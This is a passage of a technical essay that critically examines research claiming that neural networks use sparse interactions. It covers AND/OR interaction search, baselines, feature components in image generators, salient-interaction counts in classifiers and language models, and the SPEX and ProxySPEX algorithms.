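Each mask S has its own p(S), which can take any value without changing the sum of the two parts, v(S). Applying the AND formula to one part and the OR formula to the other therefore always describes the outputs exactly. For n variables, there are 2^(n+1) interaction values to match 2^n outputs.

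The search starts with all p(S) values at zero and adjusts them to reduce the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR interactions. Minimizing the L1 norm, an approach statisticians call the lasso, tends to push many interactions to exactly zero. The L1 norm also changes continuously, so a gradual search can reduce it in small steps. Counting the non-zero interactions would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so a gradual search can't use it to decide which way to adjust the p(S) values.

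Here are four exact descriptions of the eight "green hand" outputs:

| Description | Interaction values | L1 norm | Salient at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, p = 0 | AND: he 0.025, green 0.1, hand 0.15, pair 1.0; OR: he 0.025, green 1.1, hand 1.15, pair −1.0 | 4.55 | 6 |
| OR only | he 0.05, green 2.2, hand 2.3, pair −2.0 | 6.55 | 3 |
| AND only | he 0.05, green 0.2, hand 0.3, pair 2.0 | 2.55 | 3 |
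| Mixed | he 0.05, hand 0.1, AND pair 2.2, OR pair 0.2 | 2.55 | 2 |

No exact description can have an L1 norm below 2.55, because all the interactions are active on the intact sentence and their values must add up to 2.55. The AND-only and mixed descriptions both reach this minimum, so the search can return either. But they differ in the number of salient interactions and in what they imply about the network. "Green" has an effect of its own in the AND-only description, while in the mixed one it acts only together with "hand", through an AND and an OR. Such ties may help explain why Chen, Lou and colleagues found such different interactions when they ran the search twice on the same sentence.

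Minimizing the L1 norm can also set half of the AND and OR interactions to zero for any network, even one with random outputs. There are twice as many interactions as outputs to match, and by a standard result of linear programming, at least one solution with the smallest L1 norm has no more non-zero values than there are outputs. This matters when papers report sparsity as a share of all possible interactions. Fifty salient interactions are 4.9 percent of the 1,024 possible ANDs, but 2.4 percent of the 2,048 possible ANDs and ORs.

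### Removing small noise

In their note, Li and Zhang also describe the small shifts in the outputs that Ren, Gao and colleagues used against noise. They suggest limiting these shifts to 5 percent of |v(N) − v(∅)|, or 0.1275 in the example. The search can then delete "he", because that changes no output by more than 0.05.

Small shifts in the outputs can produce a large shift in an interaction. The AND interaction of five variables adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if each output may move by 5 percent of the total change, the interaction can move by as much as 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 times that change. This is why the step works so well against noise, which the formula amplifies in the same way. For the same reason, a close match to the outputs does not guarantee that the interactions are close to their original values.

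In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues combine the split and the noise removal in one optimization problem. They minimize the L1 norm of all AND and OR interactions while keeping the error in every masked output within a tolerance of 0.02 times the mean output change. They also use this tolerance as the threshold for salience. They acknowledge that the objective "is designed to encourage sparsity" and say the critical question is whether the interactions are sparse in practice.

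Ren, Li and colleagues were more cautious about such searches in their earlier work. They removed weak interactions one by one but did not fit the values freely, because they thought automatically optimized effects usually lack support for their "physical meanings". The values from the later search are still formally Harsanyi dividends, but of the adjusted AND and OR parts, which the network never computes separately.

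### Choosing baselines for sparsity

Adjusting the baseline values can also make interactions sparser. Ren, Li and colleagues adjust them to minimize the L1 norm of the interactions, and call this the safest way to improve conciseness because the full set of interactions still matches the outputs exactly. The match is exact for any baseline, but changing the baseline changes the masked inputs and therefore the outputs that the interactions have to match. The AND-OR split leaves those outputs unchanged.

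If every variable's baseline were equal to its actual value, masking would change nothing. All 1,024 outputs would be the same, and every interaction except that of the empty set would be zero. The explanation would be perfectly sparse and exact, but would contain no information about how the network uses its input. The limit that Ren, Li and colleagues set on how far a baseline may move is therefore as important as the search.

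Learned baselines can still be worthwhile, because crude masks may themselves trigger responses in the network. But if researchers select a baseline because it makes interactions sparse, that sparsity isn't independent evidence that the baseline or the explanation is right.

### What a fair comparison requires

To show that one network has sparser interactions than another, researchers would have to use the same inputs, variables, baseline values, output scale, choice of ANDs and ORs, tolerance and threshold for both. Ren, Li and colleagues report that adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, produces much sparser interactions. This difference reflects the networks rather than the method, provided that both networks go through the same procedure. If the baselines are learned separately for each network, they may account for part of the difference.

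To measure how much sparsity the search produces by itself, a researcher could also shuffle a network's outputs among the masks and repeat the search. The outputs for the intact and fully masked inputs would stay in place to keep the tolerance the same. Shuffling preserves the range of the outputs but destroys their relationship to particular words or patches. If the real outputs gave 50 salient interactions and the shuffled ones 400, the search alone couldn't explain the lower count. Reporting the count before and after each step would show how much the split and the noise removal each contribute.

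Chen, Cheng and colleagues used this type of control in their StyleGAN test, with random numbers in place of a trained feature. Shuffling the trained feature's own values would be a stricter test, because random numbers may differ from the feature in size and distribution as well as structure.

### The cost of exact computation

All of these measures quickly become slow to compute, because each additional variable doubles the number of masked inputs. If a network took one millisecond per run, ten variables would take about a second and 13 about eight seconds. Twenty-five variables would take more than nine hours for one picture, and over a year for the 1,000 pictures that Zhang and colleagues used to test image classifiers. The search for a sparse split also grows with the number of variables. Li and Zhang write each formula as a table with 2^n rows and 2^n columns, which has about a million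 entries for ten variables and 67 million for 13. Chen, Cheng and colleagues needed about half an hour on four graphics cards for the image generators, where each of the 512 starting values requires its own optimization.

The experiments therefore use about 8 to 13 variables, which the researchers have to choose. Li and Zhang group the 2,500 points of each three-dimensional shape into eight to ten parts, such as the seat and front wheel of a motorbike. For photographs, they label parts of the foreground and average the interactions over several strengths of the background. Because the interaction formula is linear, these averages equal the interactions of the averaged output, and averaging tends to smooth out irregular variation. Zhang and colleagues select the ten image patches with the strongest average activation, and pick meaningful phrases from prompts by hand.

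Such choices can remove interactions before the calculation begins. If a researcher treats "green hand" as one phrase, the example has only two variables, with interaction values of 0.05 for "he" and 2.5 for the phrase, and the interaction between "green" and "hand" becomes a property of a single variable. To check whether their results depended on labels drawn by people, Li and Zhang divided face photographs into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels found by an algorithm. The interactions were still sparse. This reduces the concern about hand-picked parts, but the number of parts was still small.

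The same count of salient interactions also indicates more sparsity when there are more variables. Fifty interactions are about 10 percent of the 512 possible ANDs for nine variables, but 0.6 percent of the 8,192 for 13. The claim that networks use only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions would be most striking for inputs with hundreds of words or patches, where nobody can compute them all. Faster algorithms, such as the one in *Learning to Understand*, assume sparsity, so researchers who use them to test for it have to check the resulting description on masked inputs the algorithm hasn't used.

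## Do image generators build pictures from sparse feature components?

Chen, Cheng and colleagues use sparsity to decide whether a network has a clear representation structure. They assume that an image generator works as if it were pasting together regional patterns learned in training, rather than producing each pixel separately. A generated face, for example, might be an overlay of patterns for the eyes, the mouth and the hair. They try to find the feature component behind each pattern, then check whether these components are sparse.

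Earlier researchers explained image generators by finding either directions in a network's internal space that change a face's age or pose, or single neurons that draw trees or doors. Chen, Cheng and colleagues object that moving along such a direction usually changes the whole picture, and that a collection of directions doesn't make up the complete feature.

### Three axioms

The feature components must satisfy three axioms. Completeness requires the baseline feature f₀ and all the components to add up to the feature f. Spatial boundedness requires each component to change only the patches in its action field. Consistency requires each component to add the same pattern to the picture regardless of which other components are already present.

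Completeness concerns only the feature, but the other two axioms concern the layers that turn the feature into a picture. Those layers are non-linear, so they may not respond to a component in the same way each time. Suppose a patch's brightness is the square of one coordinate. Adding 2 to that coordinate raises the brightness by 4 when the coordinate starts at 0, but by 16 when it starts at 3. The components would still add up to the feature, but the patterns they produce would be inconsistent.

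If all three axioms hold, the picture is also a sum of the baseline picture and one regional pattern per component. To draw a set S of patches, the network then needs only the components whose action fields overlap S. The paper calls this linear additivity, and the method uses it to recover the components.

### The minimal feature

For every set S of patches, the researchers search for a minimal feature f̂_S. This is the smallest feature from which the remaining layers still draw the patches in S correctly, whatever happens to the rest of the picture. They look only at features between the baseline and the real one:

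f̂_S = f₀ + α ⊙ (f − f₀),

where α has one value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A coordinate with α = 0 stays at its baseline value, and one with α = 1 takes its full value in f. The search adjusts α to make

‖f̂_S‖₁ + (λ/|S|) · (error on the patches in S)

as small as possible, while keeping the error below a fixed tolerance. The first term is the sum of the feature's absolute values. The weight λ, between 1,000 and 10,000 depending on the network, determines how much accuracy counts against size.

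### From minimal features to components

The components come from the OR formula that Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, applied to stones on a board. With N as the set of all the patches, the component for an action field A is

Δf_A = −Σ (−1)^(|A| − |L|) · f̂_{N∖L}, summed over every subset L of A.

This calculation applies to each coordinate separately. In a picture with two patches, for example, a coordinate with a baseline value of 0 might have to be 5 to draw patch 1, 4 to draw patch 2, and 7 to draw both.

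| Action field | Calculation | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 only | 7 − 4 | 3 |
| Patch 2 only | 7 − 5 | 2 |
| Patches 1 and 2 | 5 + 4 − 7 − 0 | 2 |

The full requirement for drawing both patches is 7, while patch 1 alone requires 5 and patch 2 alone requires 4. The component for patch 1 is therefore 7 − 4 = 3, and the component for patch 2 is 7 − 5 = 2. The shared component is the amount counted twice when the separate requirements are added, which is 5 + 4 − 7 = 2. The network needs a patch's own component and the shared one to draw that patch alone, and all three components to draw both.

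A coordinate that sets the lighting for the whole picture would be equally necessary for every patch. If the requirement is 7 for each of two patches and also 7 for both together, the component is 0 for each patch and 7 for the shared field. The formula is less natural for a coordinate that matters only when both patches are drawn, such as one that joins an edge running between them. If its requirement is 0 for each patch alone and 7 for both together, the component is 7 for each patch and −7 for the shared field. The −7 cancels the 7 assigned to each patch, even though neither patch needs the coordinate on its own.

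### What the algebra guarantees

Like universal matching, linear additivity holds whatever numbers go into the formula, so some of the experiments would succeed even with dense components. In one, Chen, Cheng and colleagues gradually add all the components whose action fields cover a chosen patch, and the patch appears. But the sum of those components and the baseline algebraically equals the minimal feature for that patch, which the search had already selected because it draws the patch correctly. The same applies when they build up a picture one patch after another. These experiments show that the search and the arithmetic worked, and that a user could control the generation of a patch.

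The components add up to f̂_N − f₀, where f̂_N is the minimal feature for all the patches, so completeness holds only if f̂_N equals f, as the paper's proof assumes. But a search for the smallest sufficient feature need not restore a coordinate that doesn't affect the patches. Suppose such a coordinate is 0 in the baseline and 7 in f. If the search always leaves it at 0, it is 0 in every component, so their sum is 7 too low. A researcher could avoid this by setting f̂_N equal to f by hand. With nine patches, the OR formula would then give the coordinate +7 in each of the 256 components with an odd number of patches and −7 in each of the 255 with an even number. These values add up to 7, as completeness requires, but all 511 are large. For coordinates that don't affect the patches, the method can therefore achieve exact completeness or sparsity, but not both.

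The formula doesn't imply boundedness or consistency, because both depend on how the network responds to features it never produces in normal use. It doesn't imply sparsity either. These are the three claims the experiments can test.

### Four generators

The study covers four generators. BigGAN and StyleGAN are generative adversarial networks, which are trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. NVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and redraw them. The fourth is a diffusion model. Diffusion models normally turn noise into a picture over many steps, but Score identity Distillation (SiD) uses a diffusion model to train a generator that does this in one step. *Score identity Distillation* (2024) reports results on faces and animals, among other pictures. A one-step generator suits the analysis because each layer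 computes one feature per picture instead of a new one at every step.

Nine patches give 512 components for each picture. To test a component, the researchers add it to the feature, run the remaining layers and subtract the earlier picture from the new one. The difference is the component's regional pattern.

BigGAN's later layers receive the feature and also the input code, the random numbers and category label from which BigGAN generates the picture, so the feature alone may not determine the result. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Cheng and colleagues kept one feature fixed and changed the code. The background changed slightly but the main object did not, so they concluded that the feature contained most of the information.

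### Do the patterns stay in their action fields?

For each component, the researchers divide the L2 norm of its regional pattern inside the action field by the L2 norm of the whole pattern. They report that every value exceeded 97.9 percent. A component near that bound could still leave a visible trace outside the field, because L2 norms combine as squares. A pattern with 97.9 percent of its norm inside the field has 0.979² = 95.8 percent of its squared norm there and 4.2 percent outside. The norm of the outside part is the square root of 0.042, or about 20 percent of the whole.

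The size of the action field also matters. If the nine patches made up the whole picture, a pattern spread evenly over the picture would score 33 percent for a field of one patch, 67 percent for four, 94 percent for eight and, automatically, 100 percent for all nine. A result above 97.9 percent is therefore strong evidence when the field is small but weak evidence when it is large. About half of the 511 possible fields contain five or more patches.

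In a second, more demanding experiment, the researchers chose a patch and added increasing numbers of the components whose action fields leave it out. The patch stayed close to its appearance in the baseline picture while the rest of the picture took shape. With all these components added, the feature differed from the real one only by the part the search had assigned to the patch. The search had shown that this part was enough to draw the patch, and this experiment shows that the network can't draw the patch without it.

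The result also bears on sparsity. In the two-patch example, the component for patch 2 adds 2 to the coordinate, and boundedness requires that this never change patch 1. Depending on which other components are present, the addition moves the coordinate from 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, so patch 1 must look the same before and after each of these moves. If patch 1 only changes in one direction as the coordinate rises, it can't change at all between 0 and 7, but then it wouldn't need the coordinate to be 5. A coordinate split among several components thus tends to violate boundedness unless other coordinates compensate, while one that belongs to a single component doesn't have this problem. If every coordinate belonged to a single component, at most one in 511 of the elements in the components would be non-zero, so good boundedness and element-level sparsity should occur together.

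Some of the boundedness may come from the networks' design. The later layers of such generators are largely convolutional, so each position on the feature's grid mainly influences the nearby part of the picture. A generator with random weights would also have some of this locality, so researchers would need to repeat the test on an untrained copy to find out how much comes from training.

The consistency test compares the patterns that one component produces in different contexts. The researchers first add the components needed for some set of patches outside the component's action field, then add the component itself and record what changes. They repeat this for other sets and average the resulting patterns. The inconsistency score for each context is the L2 norm of the difference from the average pattern, divided by the norm of the average, so a pattern identical to the average scores 0.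 The researchers report small scores, and the patterns they show look alike across contexts. This is informative because the layers are non-linear, but components with large action fields pass more easily because there are fewer contexts to test them in. A single-patch field has 256 contexts, while an eight-patch field has only two, with the ninth patch drawn or not.

### Transfer between pictures

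If a network builds pictures from stored patterns, it should reuse them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues took pairs of generated pictures of the same kind of object and ranked each picture's components by L2 norm. They counted how many of the first picture's top 20 action fields were among the second picture's top 100. The average was 88.0 percent for NVAE (about 18 of the 20) and 76.3 percent for SiD (about 15).

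If the second picture's 100 fields were chosen at random from the 511 non-empty action fields, about 20 percent of the first picture's fields, or four out of 20, would match by chance. The reported figures are about four times as high. The long second list raises the chance level, which would be only about 4 percent for two lists of 20.

Random selection is a weak baseline, however, because the size of an action field may affect its rank. As with scalar interactions, the formula amplifies noise more in larger sets. If the minimal features contained only independent noise and had thousands of coordinates, the components with the largest fields would have the largest norms in every picture. The 46 fields with seven or more patches would fill the top 20 of the first picture and would all be in the top 100 of the second, so the transfer rate would be 100 percent without any shared structure.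 Likewise, if a network drew patches mostly one or two at a time, the 45 fields of those sizes would lead both lists whatever the pictures showed.

The measure also compares only the action fields, so two components count as a match if they cover the same patches, even if one draws an eye and the other a pair of sunglasses. The evidence that the patterns are similar comes from displayed examples, which do look alike. NVAE was trained on CelebA and SiD on FFHQ, both collections of face photographs in which the eyes and mouth usually appear in about the same place. A fairer test would match fields of the same size, or compare transfer between two faces with transfer between a face and something else. Without such a test, the figures are consistent with reuse but can't show how much there is.

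### Could the search produce the sparsity?

For all four generators, the sorted values of the components' elements fall quickly and then stay close to zero. Chen, Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a property of the networks. But their search for minimal features penalizes large features and starts with every α at zero, so the search might produce some of the near-zero values.

The two-term formula above limits this effect because no coordinate can exceed its value in the real feature, so the search can't replace many weak contributions with a few strong ones. Suppose ten coordinates, each equal to 1, add up to a patch's brightness of 10. The search has to keep all ten at nearly full value, because the others can't increase to make up for a missing one.

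The search can leave out more coordinates when the real feature contains more than the picture requires. If two further coordinates add 1 and subtract 1, they cancel and the search can drop both. If the network cuts off brightness at 5, half of the total is enough. A coordinate with a very weak effect can stay at its baseline if the error stays within the tolerance. In each case the search finds the least the network could have used, which may be much less than it did use.

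The penalty can also produce zeros because, as the paper states the formula, it applies to the size of the feature and not to the distance from the baseline. If a coordinate is 2 in the baseline and 0.5 in the real feature, moving to the real value reduces the penalty, so the search should make that move for every set of patches, whether or not the picture needs it. The OR formula then assigns the entire change of −1.5 to the component covering all nine patches and 0 to the other 510 components.

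The length of the search also affects which coordinates end up near zero. In each step, α changes by the learning rate times the gradient, which measures how strongly the objective responds to that coordinate. For BigGAN, the researchers used 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so a coordinate needs an average gradient of 20 to move from 0 to 1. The average needed is 2 for StyleGAN (500 steps at 0.001) and 5 for NVAE and SiD (200 steps at 0.001). Coordinates with weaker gradients stop part of the way, and those with hardly any gradient stay near 0. Researchers could test for this by starting every α at 1 or running the search for longer, then checking whether the same coordinates end up at zero.

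In the Go study, Zhou and colleagues directly penalized the interactions among ten stones at a time in KataGo, a Go program, and still found that 15 to 20 percent of them were not negligible. The image study uses a less direct method, penalizing each minimal feature before any components are computed. In an earlier version, the researchers also shifted every minimal feature slightly to reduce the total size of the components. They explained that a small change in a minimal feature might alter the components while leaving the picture almost unchanged. This weakens the case for both the components and their sparsity, since pictures that look equally good may have different decompositions.

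### The random-feature test

The search's penalty and zero start are not enough to make components sparse. The best evidence is a comparison in which Chen, Cheng and colleagues replaced one of StyleGAN's features with random numbers. The same algorithm gave dense components for the random numbers and sparse ones for the original feature.

The researchers conclude more broadly that not all networks encode sparse components. But they changed only the feature, not the network. StyleGAN's later layers were still fully trained, and they received numbers that its earlier layers would hardly ever produce. The test shows that a trained network can be given a feature with dense components, but not that an untrained or badly trained network computes such features, which a criterion for networks has to detect.

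A simpler explanation could also account for the contrast. Coordinates at their baseline values give zeros regardless of how the rest are organized. A trained feature may have many such coordinates, while a random one has almost none. The test can't distinguish this from a real division of labour among the components, and it covers only one of the four generators.

Researchers could test the broader claim by applying the algorithm to the same generator at several points in its training. The features would then come from the network itself, and researchers could see whether the components became sparser as the pictures improved. If an untrained generator already had sparse components, researchers could learn little from sparsity about what training had achieved.

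### The matching error

The researchers reconstructed features from the 30 largest components, about 6 percent of the total, and reported an error of 0.3 to 0.5 percent. This percentage is the average error per coordinate relative to the L2 norm of the whole feature, so its meaning depends on D, the number of coordinates in the layer.

The average absolute value of a vector's coordinates can't exceed their root mean square, which is the L2 norm divided by √D. An all-zero reconstruction therefore has an error of at most 1/√D of the norm.

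| Coordinates in the layer | Largest possible error of an all-zero reconstruction | Average error implied by 0.4 percent, relative to the root-mean-square coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.78% | 51% |
| 65,536 | 0.39% | 102% |
| 262,144 | 0.20% | 205% |

The last row is realistic for SiD. Its teacher models come from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), where the corresponding type of network has 256 channels at its lowest resolution. A layer with 256 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 262,144 coordinates. If the reported percentage is literally the average error divided by the norm, the 30 components would reconstruct such a layer less accurately than setting every coordinate to zero.

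That is possible, because components with opposite signs can cancel, so dropping some of them may leave large errors. The researchers more likely calculated the percentage differently than their formula indicates.

Even a correct ratio could make the reconstruction look better than it is, because the reconstruction includes the baseline feature, which the method is given. Suppose the minimal feature has a norm of 100 but differs from the baseline by a vector with a norm of only 10. An error with a norm of 0.4 would be 0.4 percent of the feature but 4 percent of the difference, which is the part the components have to account for.

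An earlier version of the paper counts whole components directly, and the result is much less favourable to sparsity. For BigGAN, Chen, Cheng and colleagues removed components from the feature in descending order of L2 norm until the picture resembled the baseline picture. For most samples, they judged the top 60 percent of the components to be salient. With nine patches, that would be about 307 of 511. This standard differs from that of the reconstruction with 30 components, since a component can visibly affect the picture without being essential for a good approximation. Still, the count shows that components can be numerous even when most of their elements are near zero. Plotting the reconstruction error against the number of components kept, with both the error and the departure from the baseline measured as L2 norms, would show how few components these generators need.

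## How many interactions do trained classifiers and language models use?

Classifiers and language models give a single score, such as the log odds of a category or of the next word, so researchers can count salient interactions directly instead of sorting the coordinates of vectors. Zhang's group usually reports about 10 to 150 per input. That is far fewer than arbitrary outputs would require, but a network that responds smoothly to masking might need few interactions anyway.

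### Counts for about ten variables

Li and Zhang trained small networks to judge tic-tac-toe positions, locate a device from wireless signals, and recognize handwritten digits, eyeglasses and three-dimensional shapes. They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. For the shapes, which they divided into eight to ten parts, that range could be between 2 and 31 percent of the possible AND interactions.

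Zhang and colleagues studied larger networks. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each category of the ImageNet collection, and PointNet, a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, on 100 motorbikes. They also tested language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families on 100 sentences about subjects such as public health and economic policy. For the language models, the score was the log odds of the next token (a word or part of a word) that the model predicted. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks. With ten variables, this is about 1 to 8 percent of the 1,024 numbers needed to fit arbitrary outputs.

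The lowest average is hard to interpret, because a network that only adds up the separate effects of ten variables also has ten interactions. Li and Zhang deliberately produced a similar result by altering a set of bird photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red, then training three image classifiers to tell them apart. Combinations of patches accounted for little of the interaction strength in these networks, because colour alone was enough for the task. A network can therefore have very few interactions when it has learned a shortcut and almost nothing about birds.

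The language models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the number of interactions changed little with size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity is "an intrinsic organizing principle" of what a network learns. But they divided each prompt into ten words or phrases for every model, so they couldn't detect whether larger models make more use of relationships spread over hundreds of words. They also didn't test any of the much larger commercial models.

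*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a study of fine-tuning, gives a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions, citing earlier work by the group. The three ranges overlap, but they agree only roughly because they are based on different thresholds and output scores.

### What an R² of 0.997 rules out

Zhang and colleagues kept the 100 largest AND and OR interactions for each input and obtained an R² of 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 between models. The typical error was therefore about 5 percent of the standard deviation of the outputs. To judge how good this fit is, we need to know how well 100 terms could fit outputs with no structure.

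Parity patterns form an orthonormal basis once they are scaled, meaning that they are at right angles to each other and all have length one. R² is then the share of the total squared weight that a researcher keeps, leaving aside the constant term. If the outputs are independent Gaussian random numbers, the weights are too, and the largest tenth of them hold about 44 percent of that total just because they were selected for size. An R² of 0.44 from 100 of 1,024 terms would therefore be no evidence of structure.

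The AND and OR functions aren't orthonormal, so the 44 percent figure is only a guide for them. There are about twice as many functions as outputs, and having more functions to choose from can improve the fit. But keeping the largest weights doesn't guarantee the best fit when functions overlap.

A counting argument gives a firmer limit on how well sparse interactions can fit random outputs. With the best possible weights, any 100 functions fixed in advance explain on average about 10 percent of the variance of 1,024 random outputs. The chance that they explain at least 75 percent is about 1 in 10^213. There are about 10^172 ways to choose 100 functions from 2,048, so the chance that any choice explains at least 75 percent is still below 1 in 10^40. An R² of 0.997 therefore rules out independent random outputs, however thorough the search for sparse interactions.

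A network that gives similar outputs for similar masks is a more demanding comparison, because a few simple terms may describe it well. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), an independent study from Berkeley and Santa Barbara, measured how well such terms describe DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge sentiment, on film reviews of 8 to 15 words. One weight per word gave an R² of 0.84. Adding a weight for every pair of words raised it to 0.96, and adding one for every triple raised it to 0.99.

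For ten words, this means 10 weights, then 55, then 175, without any search for the most important combinations. The networks and inputs differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, much of a high R² may reflect only that small groups of words account for most of the variation. To isolate sparsity's contribution, researchers could compare the 100 selected interactions with 100 low-order ones chosen without looking at the outputs.

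### Finding interactions in long texts

Kang and colleagues also examined texts far too long for exact calculation. Some of the same researchers had earlier developed an algorithm, in *Learning to Understand*, that recovers AND interactions directly, but Kang and colleagues write that it fails in practice because AND interactions amplify noise. Their new algorithm, SPEX, recovers Fourier coefficients instead, assuming that few are large and that these involve few variables.

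To separate the large coefficients from one another, SPEX first combines eight random masking patterns in all possible ways, which gives 256 masks. With so few masks, many parity patterns look identical, so their coefficients merge into 256 sums. If only about 100 coefficients matter, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. SPEX repeats this with three sets of random patterns, so coefficients that merge in one set may be separate in another.

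SPEX then has to find out which words each isolated coefficient involves. Suppose we reverse the state of the word "never" in every mask, hiding it where it was visible and showing it where it was hidden. A coefficient's contribution changes sign if it involves "never" and stays the same otherwise. Testing 1,000 words one at a time would take 1,000 rounds, so SPEX reverses groups of words, chosen using a code designed to correct errors in transmitted messages. The pattern of sign changes identifies the few words in an interaction in the same way that the code locates the few errors in a message.

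For about 1,000 to 2,000 words, SPEX needs 55 such groups plus one round without reversals. This comes to 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 masked runs, compared with at least 2^974 for an exact calculation. When the algorithm identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it, which may isolate another coefficient.

Kang and colleagues tested the results on 10,000 new random masks per text. They used DistilBERT for film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting over a paragraph, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average R² for some of the length groups. The comparison methods that give one score per variable are LIME, which fits a sparse linear model, and the Banzhaf value.

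| Dataset and number of variables | Coefficients found by SPEX | R² of SPEX | R² of best rival with one score per variable | R² of best rival with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | too slow to run |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow to run |
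| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow to run |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow to run |

The long texts provide the best evidence for sparsity. In film reviews of more than 1,000 words, 82 coefficients on average explained 71 percent of the variation, while the best method with one score per word explained 59 percent. Random outputs could not give such a result, because 82 is a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000 or more coefficients.

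The perfect match on short reviews is less impressive because SPEX used an average of 370 coefficients, or 37 percent of those possible. For reviews of 8 to 11 words, it also used many more masked runs than testing every mask would have required.

The number of coefficients falls as reviews lengthen, but so does R², which suggests that SPEX finds less of the structure in longer reviews. The lower count therefore doesn't show that the network uses fewer interactions for them. The 29 percent of the variation left unexplained in the longest reviews may come from many small effects, from interactions of higher order than SPEX looks for, or from large coefficients that it failed to separate. On the longer DROP texts, 45 percent remains unexplained. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the structure isn't sparse, so a poor fit might mean that the network is dense or that the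 algorithm needs more runs.

Some of the interactions also make sense to a reader. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX found the double negative "never fails", while methods that give each word a single score treated both words as positive. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, its most important three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. These two examples don't show how often this happens, but Kang and colleagues also compared the top ten interactions with the human markings on shorter HotpotQA texts. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than rival methods did with the same number of masked runs.

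### Hierarchies of interactions

SPEX still needs tens of thousands of runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important interactions tend to form hierarchies. If a set of three words has a large Fourier coefficient, the pairs inside it usually do too.

To measure this, they ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 image-caption pairs, continuing on each until R² exceeded 0.9. For each set of variables with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one variable at a time and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80 percent of cases.

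The ProxySPEX algorithm uses this pattern by fitting decision trees to the network's outputs on random masks. A decision tree splits on one variable at a time, so it tends to build large combinations from smaller ones. The algorithm fits hundreds or thousands of trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree's Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly from its branches. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients for terms without the split variable, and half their difference gives those for terms with it. A researcher can therefore read the interactions from the trees without running the network again.

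Butler and colleagues tested the method on texts of up to 512 words and on images with captions. With the same number of runs, its descriptions were about 15 to 25 percent more faithful on average than sparse linear ones. Around 200 coefficients fitted the network about as well as the complete set of trees did, although the trees did not fit it perfectly. In another test, the variables were the 50,000 training images of an image classifier, and the output was the classifier's score on a test image after training on a subset of them. In simulations, the trees performed worse when the interactions were sparse but not hierarchical.

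These hierarchies connect the Fourier results with the AND interactions that Zhang's group counts. An AND interaction can be computed from Fourier coefficients F by

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over every set T that contains S.

The AND interaction of a set S can be non-zero only if S lies inside a set with a non-zero Fourier coefficient. One isolated coefficient for five variables therefore produces 32 AND interactions, including that of the empty set. But if the list of Fourier coefficients includes every subset of each of its sets, the conversion adds no new sets. There are then at most as many AND interactions as Fourier coefficients, so sparsity in one vocabulary implies sparsity in the other.

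Real networks meet this condition only approximately. The formula also magnifies small errors, by a factor of 32 for a set of five variables, so a coefficient that is negligible in the Fourier description may matter for AND interactions.

We would also expect these hierarchies if networks responded to a few ANDs, since an AND has Fourier coefficients of equal size for every subset of its variables. This gives the choice of AND functions some support from researchers outside the Shanghai group. However, a smooth function in which larger combinations have steadily weaker effects would show the same pattern, even if it had many small interactions.

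### From random weights to overfitting

If density were a sign of noise, we would expect an untrained network, whose weights are random, to have dense interactions, and training to make them sparser. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tracked interactions during training in image classifiers, language models for film reviews and a network for three-dimensional shapes. They summed the absolute values of the salient interactions of each order and compared the totals.

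Before training, most of the interaction strength was in the medium orders. In the first phase, interactions of medium and high order weakened towards zero while those of low order strengthened. In the second phase, the networks gradually learned interactions of increasing order. This phase began at about the time the error on test data started to exceed the error on training data, the usual sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues later found the same pattern in VGG-16, an image classifier, trained for 256 epochs (passes through the training data). After eight epochs, most of the strength was in single image patches and pairs of patches.

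The starting distribution resembles what noise would produce, but that alone doesn't show that an untrained network behaves like noise. If the outputs for ten variables were independent noise, 79 percent of the total strength under the AND formula would fall in orders four to seven, with a peak at six. Those orders contain 77 percent of all non-empty sets, because there are more ways to choose five variables out of ten than one or nine. Any network whose interactions were all about the same size would therefore have much the same distribution.

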